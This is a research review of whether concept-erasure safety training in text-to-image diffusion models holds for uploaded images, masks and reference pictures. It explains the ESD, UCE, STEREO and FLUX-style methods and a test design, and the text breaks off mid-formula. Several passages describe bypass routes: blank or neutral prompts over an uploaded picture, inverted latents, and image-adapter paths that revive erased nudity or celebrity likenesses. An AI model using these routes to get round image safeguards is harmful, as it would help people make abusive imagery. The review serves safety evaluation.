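# Does image-generator safety trained on text prompts hold for uploaded images, masks and reference pictures?

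## How image generators take words and pictures, and how they are made safer

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-studied ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Much of the research on their safety uses Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. Developers trained these models on huge collections of web images with little filtering, so the models can produce pornography, likenesses of real people and imitations of living artists. One common remedy is to train the finished model a little further, using text prompts, until a forbidden phrase produces a different picture. Prompt-trained safety means changes to a model's weights, learned from text prompts, that are meant to stop it producing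 certain content. Its most studied form is concept erasure, which edits or fine-tunes a model so that naming a concept no longer produces it.

The same models also accept picture inputs, which are any visuals the user supplies to steer generation, such as a photograph to alter or a sketch to follow. The safety training used text prompts, which leaves open whether it still works when the forbidden content is in a picture.

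Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, tried this with harmless subjects, including the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat and the Star Wars robot R2-D2. They applied three erasure methods (Moderator, UCE and MACE) to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Earlier work had shown that all three suppress a concept when a prompt names it. They then gave each edited model 50 pictures of each subject, with an empty prompt, and had it rebuild them. The edited models did this about as faithfully as the unedited one. On LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is 0 for identical images, every model scored 0.03 for both subjects. The pixel error for Grumpy Cat was 33.04 without erasure and between 33.00 and 33.09 with it, on a scale that runs to about 887.

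Das and colleagues argue that a concept really gone from a model's weights should be gone whether the user starts from text or from a picture, because the same network generates the image in both cases. Their result shows that the edits did not stop the models from reproducing a supplied picture. It is weaker evidence about what the edited models could still draw unaided, because the procedure computes its starting noise from the original picture, and a near-copy may need little help from the model. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) reports that erasure also failed for sexual content in a different setup. Given an explicit prompt and a starting picture that was already explicit, none of five earlier erasure methods kept even 30 percent of the outputs free of nudity.

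### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, to save computation. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps roughly what the eye would notice. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, one of the settings tested in the paper, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. A matching decoder turns a latent back into an image.

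To train the generator itself, developers encode an image into its latent z₀ and mix in random noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t is the timestep, which measures how far the noising has gone. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. A second network, the denoiser, takes the noisy latent zₜ, the timestep t and a text condition c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂(zₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖². The text condition comes from a text encoder. Stable Diffusion usually uses the one from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions.

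To generate an image from a prompt, the program reverses the process. It starts with a latent of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in the latent, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat until the latent is clean enough to decode. The early steps set the broad layout and the later ones add detail. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a portrait of the actor Paul Walker, which starts as a vague outline that could be anyone and takes on a specific identity only after a turning point.

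Only one of the denoiser's three inputs comes from text. This hardly matters in ordinary text-to-image use, because the latent starts as noise and the prompt guides whatever forms in it. But a user who uploads a photograph can put content into the latent before the first denoising step.

### How words and parts of the picture steer the result

Words reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers. From each location in the half-finished picture, such a layer computes a query vector; from each piece of the prompt it computes a key vector and a value vector. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each word should count at each location, then adds up the values in those proportions:

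attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the raw match scores into proportions that sum to one. One learned matrix converts the text into keys, and another converts it into values. Many erasure methods work by changing these two matrices.

Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys and values, like the queries, come from the picture. Each part of the image draws on the other parts, which is how a car's front and back wheels come to match. The prompt does not enter this calculation directly.

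In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar images of a car from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car", and mapped what each kind of layer contributed. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word being in the prompt, while self-attention added car features either way. This is limited evidence, since it is one illustration from one block of one network, but it fits the architecture and suggests where a safeguard tied to words could miss a picture.

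### What guidance does, and what an empty prompt does to it

Left alone, the denoiser follows prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual correction for diffusion models that take a condition. At each step the model makes two noise estimates, with the condition and without it, and the program combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − w · ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)

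The symbol ∅ stands for "no text" and w is the guidance strength. A larger w pushes the result further in the direction of the prompt. Ho and Salimans dropped the condition at random during training so that one network could make both estimates. Papers on Stable Diffusion often write the same rule as ε̂(∅) + α(ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)), where α = 1 + w.

In Stable Diffusion, "no text" (∅) is the text encoder's output for the empty string, as *DiG-IN* (2023), a paper on probing image classifiers, explains. If the user leaves the prompt blank, c therefore equals ∅, the two estimates are identical, and the formula reduces to ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) for any value of w. No wording then steers the image. The model produces an arbitrary picture if it starts from random noise, but if it starts from a latent that already holds an uploaded photograph, the photograph supplies the content. This makes the blank prompt a useful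 test condition, because it removes the words that the safety training relied on.

### Where each picture input enters

Image-to-image generation starts from a partly noised version of a supplied image instead of pure noise. A strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how much noise the program adds first. The approach comes from SDEdit, an editing method that only partly noises the original image and so, as Das and colleagues note, preserves its structure. Generation can also start from an inverted latent, which is noise computed from an existing image so that the model regenerates that image. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, attribute the interest in inversion to a weakness of plain noising, which can wipe out details or change objects that the user wanted to keep.

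Inpainting fills a masked region of an image so that it fits the rest. One method, which Rombach and colleagues call concatenation, stacks the mask and the visible part of the picture on top of the noisy latent as extra channels and gives them to the denoiser at every step. Sketches, edge maps and depth maps generally come in through a control network, a side module that developers train on pairs of control images and finished pictures. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes these modules as lightweight additions to an existing model.

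A reference image shows a subject or style that the output should share without copying the image pixel by pixel. It can enter the model through extra attention layers. *AnyEdit* (2024) places a new cross-attention layer beside each existing one, computes the new layer's keys and values from image features, and adds its output to that of the text layer. The new layer has its own matrices, so an edit to the model that changes only the text matrices leaves them unchanged.

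Users can also turn reference images into a learned embedding, an artificial word vector fitted to those images and then used in a prompt. Textual Inversion, the technique that Weng and colleagues use, keeps the denoiser frozen and adjusts only the vector until the model's noise estimates fit the reference images. Unlike the other picture inputs, this one enters the model through the text channel. A filter that looks for forbidden words would still find none, because the vector doesn't correspond to any dictionary word.

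Some newer models have no separate text layers where a safeguard could be added. Han and Li describe how, in the FLUX generators, text tokens and image tokens (the small units into which the model divides its input) attend to each other in both directions. An editor built this way can take an uploaded picture as more tokens in the same sequence. Han and Li's safeguard is an adapter for cross-attention, and they report that it cannot be added to FLUX without modification.

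### Where safety can sit

Developers can intervene before training by removing unwanted images from the data. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a standard set of risky requests. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so filtering roughly halved the number of flagged images. Few developers could spend that much computing time whenever a new concern came up.

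Safety can next be added in the weights of the finished model, which is what prompt-trained safety does. A related technique, Safe Latent Diffusion, adjusts the guidance formula to steer the picture away from unwanted concepts as it forms. It doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't count as prompt-trained safety.

The remaining places lie outside the generator. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks the prompt, the uploaded image or the output:

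- Prompt filters work on the text before generation. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list some that detect hostile prompts and others that have a language model rewrite them.
- A check on the uploaded image applies only to picture inputs, and can stop a forbidden photograph before the generator receives it.
- A check on the output inspects the finished picture, however the user arrived at it. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker returns a black image when it detects unsafe content, as Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe. Han and Li note that it covers 17 predefined concepts.

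Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch such checks off. This was the main argument for putting safety in the weights, and the 2023 erasure paper claimed that even someone with access to the weights could not circumvent its edits. Later work contradicted this claim. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) says that erasure methods often give "a false sense of security", because altered inputs bring the erased concept back.

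Most people use a deployed system, which combines the model with its guardrails and interface. A refusal may come from any of these layers, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. A commercial editor's rejection of a photograph is therefore poor evidence that its generator is safe with photographs, because an upload check may have blocked the file. Similarly, when an open model produces a forbidden picture even after the concept was erased from it, a product built on that model might still block the picture.

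### The main erasure methods

Six methods from this literature recur as test subjects, and all date from 2023 to 2025:

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023), by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoiser so that the concept's name steers its estimates away from the concept. It needs the name and no extra images.
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2023), from Gandikota and colleagues again with a partly different team, rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention in a single calculation, with no training, so that the concept's name gives the output of a harmless word or of an empty prompt.
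- Receler (2023), by Huang and colleagues, inserts a small eraser module after each cross-attention layer and trains it against prompts optimized to bring the concept back.
- MACE (2024), by Lu and colleagues, combines a UCE-like calculation with a small trained add-on for each concept, and can erase 100 concepts at once.
- RECE (2024), which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built on UCE, repeatedly computes the text vector that still revives the concept and erases that as well, all in about three seconds.
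- STEREO, which Srivatsan and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025, first collects many such reviving vectors and then erases the concept from the original model in one round of fine-tuning.

These methods work on the task they were built for, though incompletely. Weng and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, and an object detector found the named object in 96.1 percent of the images. After erasure, the figure fell to 26.5 percent with ESD, 18.5 percent with UCE and 15.0 percent with Receler.

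Researchers still use these methods as baselines, although newer ones exist. The benchmark *EMMA* (2025) covers ESD, UCE and MACE. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tests ESD, UCE, RECE and STEREO, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE's calculation. Generators have changed faster than the baselines. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies erasure to video and to transformer models trained with rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline because it works with any architecture that has the right kind of cross-attention matrices. The paper rules out MACE for autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, because they lack the denoising schedule that MACE requires.

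## What training on prompts changes in the model, and what it leaves alone

Every method in that list starts from a written description of what to erase. Whether the erasure also holds for photographs depends on the training objective, the formula used to score the model during training, which determines what behaviour the training corrects. This section starts with ESD because later methods reuse its objective.

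### The ESD objective

In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues start from an aim that concerns every image the model might produce. An image x should become less likely the more it looks like the concept c:

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

P₀ stands for the original model and P for the edited one, and η sets how hard the edit pushes. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule, turns this into a combination of two noise estimates that the original model can already make, one with the concept's name and one without it. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model to supply those estimates and trains another copy to match the combination. With ε̂₀ for the frozen copy and ε̂ for the copy in training, the loss is:

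‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − [ε̂₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · Δ]‖²

Δ = ε̂₀(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t, ∅)

Δ is what the concept's name adds to the estimate, and guidance amplifies it. The ESD target starts from the empty-prompt estimate and subtracts η times Δ, so after training the words "Van Gogh" steer the picture away from Van Gogh. A larger η erases more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. For nudity, η = 1 removed 83 percent of cases and lowered classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7 percent, while η = 10 removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent.

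ESD's choice of which noise estimate to train matters a great deal for picture inputs. P(x) is the model's distribution over images with no prompt attached, so the derived expression would most naturally be a target for the empty-prompt estimate, ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅). ESD instead makes it the target for ε̂(zₜ, t, c), the estimate conditioned on the concept's text. This has a practical advantage, because the empty-prompt estimate enters every guided image and changing it could harm everything the model draws. But it also means that the loss covers only the concept's text as a condition, even though the aim covered all images.

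The latents used in training also come from that text. For each update, the program starts from noise, runs the model partway through generating a picture for c, and computes the loss on the half-finished result, without using any photographs. As training erases the concept, these half-finished pictures should show less and less of it, so the model gets little training on latents that show the concept plainly, as the latent from an uploaded picture of it would.

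ESD is typical of methods that fine-tune the denoiser. Kim and Qi give a general formula for these methods, which train the edited model's estimate for one text embedding (such as "Van Gogh") to match the original model's estimate for another (such as "artist").

### What happens when the prompt is blank or neutral

The consequences show up when the edited model goes into the guidance formula. Suppose that training succeeded perfectly and left the empty-prompt estimate as it was. If the prompt is c, the two models then give:

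original: ε̃ = ε̂₀(zₜ, t, ∅) + (1 + w) · Δ

edited: ε̃ = ε̂₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − (1 + w) · η · Δ

Gandikota and colleagues measured image quality with 1 + w = 7.5. At that setting, with η = 1, erasure turns a push of 7.5Δ towards the concept into a push of 7.5Δ away from it. Guidance amplifies the erasure as long as the prompt names the concept.

With a blank prompt, the formula reduces to ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅). With a neutral instruction n, it becomes:

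ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, t, n) − w · ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)

ESD set no target for either of these terms. If someone uploads a picture of R2-D2 to a model from which ESD has erased R2-D2, and types "make it brighter", the denoiser recovers the picture of R2-D2 under the noise, as it was originally trained to do.

Even when the prompt names the concept, erasure may be weaker than the formula suggests. In the derivation, Δ corresponds to the gradient of log P₀(c | x), which measures how a small change to the image would make it look more like c. If the latent already clearly shows R2-D2, small changes can do little to increase the resemblance, so Δ should be small. The edit then subtracts little from an empty-prompt estimate that still reproduces the upload. This is a theoretical expectation, but it fits Han and Li's earlier finding that erased models mostly failed when an explicit prompt came with an explicit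 starting picture.

### Closed-form edits to the text matrices

UCE involves no pictures at all, not even half-finished ones. It replaces the matrix W₀, which turns text embeddings into attention keys or values, with the matrix W that minimises:

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, each paired with a substitute cᵢ*, and the second runs over the concepts to preserve. Both are least-squares terms, and neither contains a latent or a timestep.

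The substitute for an artist's style might be the word "art". For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt. At best, typing "nudity" into the edited model has the same effect as typing nothing, so an uploaded photograph still controls the output.

Das and colleagues explain their reconstruction results similarly, conjecturing that erasure methods depend too heavily on the prompt, while the latent holds the unwanted content. Moderator, the third method they tested, is a useful check because it changes weights throughout the denoiser. It also failed, and they note that it finds those changes by overfitting a copy of the model to unwanted images paired with their prompts. They left a proper test of the conjecture to later work.

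### Image features with their own keys and values

Reference images can avoid the edited matrices altogether when they enter through extra attention layers of their own. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, give the formula for one such adapter:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V + softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) · V′

Two new matrices compute K′ and V′ from the reference image. UCE changes only K and V, which do not appear in the second half of the sum.

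The new matrices start as copies of the text matrices, and the developers then train them with the rest of the model frozen. If the copies came from the original model, later edits to the text matrices don't change them. Ye and colleagues report that one adapter also works with other models fine-tuned from the same base, so the adapter attached to an erased model may well have been trained on the unerased one. The two paths share the queries Q and all the other layers of the denoiser, so a method that tunes those parts can affect both.

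Sending image features through the text matrices does not solve the problem either. Arc2Face, a face generator, uses a face-recognition network to compute an identity vector from a person's photograph, then substitutes that vector for one word in a fixed prompt. The result passes through the text encoder and the ordinary text matrices. Yet *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt-based erasure did not directly apply, since the prompt is always the same and users never type a name. UCE's formula specifies the output of W for the listed text embeddings but not for a face vector.

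Cancino Estrada and colleagues therefore rewrite the ESD loss with identity vectors instead of text. Because the empty condition in Arc2Face still produces a generic face, they steer the target person towards another, moderately similar identity. They also train on random mixtures of the person's vectors, so that the edit covers a region of the identity space instead of a few points. In training, they use pure noise as the starting latents to focus on the condition, so an uploaded portrait used as the starting latent would also fall outside this training.

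### Transformers that process words and pictures together

Safety training may not carry over to pictures any more easily in generators such as FLUX, even though their text and image tokens attend to each other. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows why, and the reason depends on which weights the tokens share.

Jiang and colleagues class FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 as dual-stream transformers. In these models, text and image tokens interact in attention but have separate query, key and value matrices. Developers can therefore tune only the text matrices, as existing erasure methods for FLUX do. Single-stream transformers such as Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0 join all tokens into one sequence and use the same matrices for both types. They have no cross-attention layer to edit. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the shared matrices directly, using methods built for older models,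 the output collapsed into noise.

Their remedy was to separate the two streams again. They add a small trained correction to the shared matrices and apply it only when the token being processed is text:

image tokens: H · W

text tokens: H · (W + ΔW)

H is the token's current representation and W is the original matrix. With this restriction, ESD-style training works again. On 4,703 risky prompts, detections of exposed body parts fell from 649 for the original Z-Image Turbo to 161, and detections of violence fell from 1,086 to 324.

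An uploaded picture that enters such a model as image tokens passes through the original matrices. The erasure can still affect it indirectly, because image tokens attend to the altered text tokens, but this has little effect when the prompt is blank or neutral. Z-Erase also explicitly protects the empty-prompt behaviour, by adding a penalty to its loss whenever the edited model's empty-prompt estimate departs from the original's. Jiang and colleagues included that penalty, along with a similar one for unrelated concepts, to protect image quality. Without the two penalties the method left slightly fewer detections (148), but the images were worse. FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 26.46 to 30.04. The penalties are sensible for ordinary text-to-image use, but for picture inputs they preserve behaviour that a safety team might want to change. All the robustness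 tests in the paper used altered prompts, so how the edited model treats uploads is unknown.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* puts the edit even earlier. Its method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that carries text embeddings into the generator with a substitute trained only on prompts, in which developers can switch off the features linked to a concept. The paper calls this layer a bottleneck through which "all conditioning signals must pass". That holds for text, but a photograph encoded as a starting latent reaches the generator without passing through the layer.

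### "Cannot" and "is not trained to"

With most methods, training on text prompts can also constrain what the model does with picture inputs. A denoiser uses the same weights for every input, so an update computed under one prompt can change what the model does under another prompt, or with no prompt.

The ESD-x variant of ESD tunes only the cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing artists' styles because its effect is mostly limited to prompts that name the artist. ESD-u tunes the other layers, which contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some of the same features from other artists' styles. In a test on ten kinds of object, ESD-u lowered recognition of the erased object from 78.2 to 12.6 percent, and of the other nine from 78.2 to 63.2 percent, even though their prompts never named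 the erased object. One would expect ESD-u to affect picture inputs more than ESD-x does, because the layers it tunes contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. However, these tests measured only effects across prompts and used no uploads.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection carries over without a text prompt by starting from an inverted latent and counting how often the erased concept came back. All the models tested derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

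| Model | Van Gogh style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 60% | 39.0% |
| MACE | 72% | 43.2% |
| RECE | 72% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 68% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 46% | 47.5% |

The protection carried over somewhat for Van Gogh, most of all with STEREO, and hardly at all for nudity. Good results on prompts did not predict whether it would carry over. With STEREO, neither ordinary prompts nor six prompt-based attacks ever recovered the singer Taylor Swift's likeness, but the text-free probe recovered it in 94 percent of cases.

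AdvUnlearn comes closest to being literally unable to change how the model handles image inputs. Kim and Qi list it among the methods that fine-tune the text encoder. This leaves the denoiser unchanged, so when the prompt is blank, the fine-tuning can alter only the embedding of the empty string.

Xiang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the cause. Their own method trains on pairs of pictures, one in Van Gogh's style and one showing the same scene without it. They add noise to the first picture and train the model to denoise it into the second. The training therefore includes latents that contain the concept, and it updates both self-attention and cross-attention. When they computed the loss only with the picture's text prompt, the probe still recovered the style in 66 percent of cases, against 76 percent with no erasure. Recovery fell to 2 percent when they used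 only the empty prompt, and to 0 when they used both prompts.

The condition under which the loss was computed made the difference. Including pictures in the training data and allowing training to change the image layers did little by themselves. The experiment covers one artist's style, one model and one probe. Judging by the percentages, it used only about 50 test images, so the gap between 66 and 76 percent could be chance, but the gap between 66 and 2 percent is too large for that.

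In the same experiment, training the empty-prompt estimate worsened image quality. FID, where lower is better, was 14.0 for the original model, 16.0 with the text condition alone, and 22.0 with both conditions. Xiang and colleagues brought it back to 14.7 by adding a term that holds the model to its old behaviour on the Van Gogh-free pictures.

The result also depends on which weights are updated. With the complete loss, including the empty prompt, the probe still recovered the style in 46 percent of cases when training updated only the text key and value matrices, which are the ones UCE edits. Updating all of cross-attention, including its queries and output layers, reduced this to 2 percent, and updating only self-attention reduced it to 0. Changing only the key and value matrices is probably less effective because a blank prompt supplies the same keys and values whatever picture is in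 the latent, which gives the model little way to treat a Van Gogh differently from a photograph.

Spillover can also appear to make reconstruction more accurate. Besides the harmless subjects, Das and colleagues tested the likenesses of six celebrities, and in most cases the edited models rebuilt the pictures more accurately than the original model did. For Brad Pitt, the pixel error fell from 100.19 to about 69.3. They suggest that diffusion models may rely on different weights for text and for pictures. However, three quite different edits gave errors within 0.1 of each other for Pitt, which looks more like a quirk of the baseline run than an effect of erasure. In other cases the error rose. Moderator, for example, raised it from 82.20 to 117.30 for Angelina Jolie, though the faces still looked nearly identical to the human eye.

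The claim that survives is narrower than "cannot". Training on prompts never penalises harmful output under picture inputs, so any protection there is a by-product. By-products can be real, as the Van Gogh figures suggest, but their size varies with the method and the concept, and a developer who has tested only prompts has no basis for estimating it. (Whether an edit removes a concept or merely teaches the model to avoid it is a related question, which half-finished images help to answer.)

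### When the reward judges the picture

Reinforcement learning might seem to escape this argument, because it scores finished images. The model generates a picture, a classifier rates it, and training makes highly rated pictures more likely. ForceForget, Han and Li's method, works in this way. Its objective is the average reward:

J = E[r(x₀, c)], with c drawn from a set of prompts and x₀ generated from c

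The safety part of the reward is an image classifier's score for "neutral" minus twice its score for "porn". A second part compares the image with a cleaned-up version of its caption and with a description of a clothed person, so that the model doesn't learn to produce arbitrary safe pictures.

The safety score does not depend on the prompt, so the same classifier could rate an edited photograph just as well. But training averages the score only over images that the model generates from noise. Han and Li draw each prompt c from a pool of a few general words for nudity, and the model generates each image x₀ under one of those prompts. The reward therefore never applies to an output that began as an upload.

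Reinforcement learning may still generalise better than ESD. It updates the model at each step of generating an image, including steps where nudity is already taking shape, so the model is trained to steer away from it. ForceForget did far better than older methods on explicit starting pictures, but Han and Li tested it with a prompt that named the concept, the same condition they had trained it on.

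ForceForget's effect could extend even to blank prompts, because the method sends the last four positions of the text embedding through a newly trained layer. Those positions hold only padding when the prompt is short or blank, but the layer still processes them. Han and Li report no test with a blank prompt, so it is unclear whether the layer suppresses anything in that case.

Preference training in its usual form has the same limit. Developers show raters two images generated from one prompt, and train the model to make the preferred image more likely given that prompt. The model therefore learns which images to prefer in response to text. The mathematics of both approaches also allows for uploads. A developer could sample pairs of a photograph and an instruction instead of the prompts Han and Li sample, and the reward would then cover edited photographs too.

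## Designing a test that tells copying from generating

If R2-D2 appears in an image made from a text prompt alone, the model generated it, because no picture of R2-D2 went in. When the user also uploads a picture, the model may instead have copied the robot from the upload.

The main objection to the reconstruction test by Das and colleagues is that a model may be able to copy a picture of R2-D2 without being able to generate one. Their procedure, DDPM inversion, makes copying easy because it stores separate noise for every denoising step. In its exact form, that noise is calculated to take the model's estimate to the next latent in a fixed sequence. If the same model is used for both inversion and reconstruction, its errors cancel, so even a model that cannot generate R2-D2 could rebuild the picture. The edited and original models would then score alike whether or not the erasure had worked.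 In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that inversion can make even a randomly initialised model reconstruct a target picture, and they try to exclude paths that only reconstruct the input.

How much copying matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A copied picture doesn't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of a concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where the edit to the model steers generation elsewhere and may leave the knowledge intact, from removal, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept from any input. A model could copy a picture in either case.

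The origin of the pixels matters less when the question is whether the product is safe. A user who uploads an abusive photograph and gets back a sharper one has still received harmful material. But the user already had the photograph, so this adds less harm than turning an innocent photograph into an abusive one. For this reason, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial editors, says it is debatable how an editor should respond to a neutral request to edit an unsafe picture. The study still scores a refusal as a success, because refusing can keep harmful material from spreading.

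### Controls for copying

The most important control is to run the original model, without the safety training, on the same pictures, prompts and random seeds. Only the difference between the two models' results can be attributed to the training. Das and colleagues included this baseline. Weng and colleagues don't report one for inverted latents, and neither do Han and Li for starting pictures, so their results show that the concept gets through but not how much the erasure reduced it.

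A control that takes less compute is to encode each picture into its latent and decode it immediately, without running the denoiser. Erasure methods usually leave the encoder and decoder unchanged, so this pass shows how often a detector finds the erased concept when the picture is only copied. If it finds R2-D2 in 96 percent of these copies, finding it in 95 percent of edited pictures is little evidence of whether the denoiser can still generate it. The pass also exposes a poor detector, since one that finds R2-D2 in only 60 percent of near-perfect copies will miss it in other pictures too.

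The tester can then vary the strength. At strength 0 the program adds no noise, so the output is just the upload encoded and decoded. Near strength 1 almost nothing of the upload remains, and the model works nearly from scratch. At strengths in between, the model has to replace what the noise destroyed. The useful strengths remove much of the detail but still let the original model restore the robot. If the edited model restores it just as often at those strengths, it can still draw R2-D2 from a faint trace. If it starts failing at much lower strengths than the original, it has lost the concept or learned to avoid it, and the tester cannot tell which from these results. Repeating the run with different noise helps separate copying from generating, because a copied robot keeps the same markings each time while a generated one varies.

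Lu and colleagues ran a two-point version of this sweep on images that the original model had partly denoised, for either 5 or 10 of 50 steps. With all seven erasure methods they tested, the erased concept reappeared more often from the 10-step images, which had more of the picture in place.

### Crossing pictures with prompts

These controls still don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the picture. A crossed design does this by testing pictures with and without the concept, each with a prompt that names the concept and a prompt that doesn't.

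| Picture | Prompt | What the cell can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept | Neutral | Whether the concept gets through when only the picture carries it | Whether the model drew it or copied it |
| Has the concept | Names it | Whether protection holds when text and picture agree | What happens when the user doesn't name the concept |
| Lacks the concept | Names it | Whether the model adds the concept, since there is nothing to copy | Whether it would suppress a concept already in an upload |
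| Lacks the concept | Neutral | False alarms by the detector and over-refusal by the product | Whether the safety training works |

Every picture should get the same instructions, so that any difference in behaviour between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures. Yang and colleagues do this in their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, which has six cells because it also includes requests to obscure sensitive content. They chose the safe pictures that a moderation tool scored lowest and the unsafe ones it scored highest. This makes the labels clear but leaves borderline uploads untested.

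The choice of safe pictures also affects how often harmless edits are blocked. Google's Gemini editor blocked about 11 percent of harmless edits to safe pictures on risky themes, but only 3.6 percent on everyday photographs. (The paper compares 3.6 with 14.0 percent, a figure that also includes edits to unsafe pictures.) One remedy is to use matched pairs, as in the set of 128 images described in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), where each unsafe picture has a safe version made by editing out only the harmful content.

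Han and Li tested only the two cells whose prompt names the concept, which can overstate protection. With methods such as ESD, guidance applies the trained correction at every denoising step when the prompt names the concept. It does not when the prompt is "make it brighter", and someone editing a photograph has little reason to name what is already in it.

Weng and colleagues' results fit this account but do not prove it. With UCE, and latents inverted by the original model, the erased object reappeared in 95.2 percent of outputs under a blank prompt and 34.7 percent when the prompt named it. The generic prompt "object" gave 36.9 percent, so much of the drop may come from adding any text at all rather than from the erasure. Running the original model under the same prompts would have shown how much.

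### What to count

Outcome measures describe the picture that comes back. Decision measures record only whether the system returned one.

The reproduction rate that Weng and colleagues use is the share of outputs in which an object detector finds the erased concept. It counts copied and newly generated instances alike. It also includes false alarms, whose rate can be estimated from the cell with safe pictures and neutral prompts. When the model fills in only part of a picture, the detector should be run only on that part. Lu and colleagues ran their classifier on the whole image, so it could recognise the object from the part that the model had not changed. Their similarity score covered only the filled region.

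Han and Li's "nudity removal rate" is the share of outputs in which a nudity detector finds none of five kinds of exposed body part. It doesn't measure change from the original model, so even unmodified SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, scored 94.63 percent on a standard set of risky prompts. After erasure it scored 99.03 percent. The share of flagged images therefore fell from 5.37 to 0.97 percent, an 82 percent reduction that is hard to see from the removal rates. Raw detection counts depend on which body parts are included. Of the 810 detections Han and Li list for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 375 are feet, bellies or armpits.

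The CLIP score and LPIPS fail in different ways. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and Das and colleagues treat 0.25 or more as a sign that the concept is present. Their reconstructed nude images scored 0.24, which would count as safe, yet their LPIPS distance from the originals was only 0.01, meaning they were almost identical. The CLIP score can also count a concept as present after it has been removed. When Das and colleagues changed only the facial features that identify a celebrity, the score hardly moved, probably because it also responds to clothing and setting. LPIPS doesn't measure harm. A harmful picture can score as very different from the original because the pose has changed, and a harmless one can score as nearly the same because only a small region was repaired.

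The refusal rate is a decision measure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a system may allow a request and still return a safe picture, or refuse one that would have done no harm. Their scores also count technical errors as blocks, and for Alibaba's hosted editor every block was an error, so the reason is unknown. For a deployed system, the two kinds of measure combine:

P(harmful output) = P(request allowed) × P(output harmful, given that it was allowed)

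Yang and colleagues measure only the first factor. Weng and colleagues, who test open models, measure only the second.

### A worked example

Suppose a team erases R2-D2 from an open model and runs image-to-image at one medium strength, on 800 pictures with the robot and 800 without. All numbers in this example are invented. The table gives the share of outputs in which a detector finds R2-D2.

| Picture and prompt (invented data) | Original model | Edited model |
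|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, neutral prompt | 95% | 92% |
| R2-D2, prompt names R2-D2 | 97% | 40% |
| No R2-D2, prompt names R2-D2 | 80% | 8% |
| No R2-D2, neutral prompt | 1% | 1% |

Encoding and decoding the R2-D2 pictures without generation gives 96 percent. For a proportion p from n separate pictures, an approximate 95% interval is:

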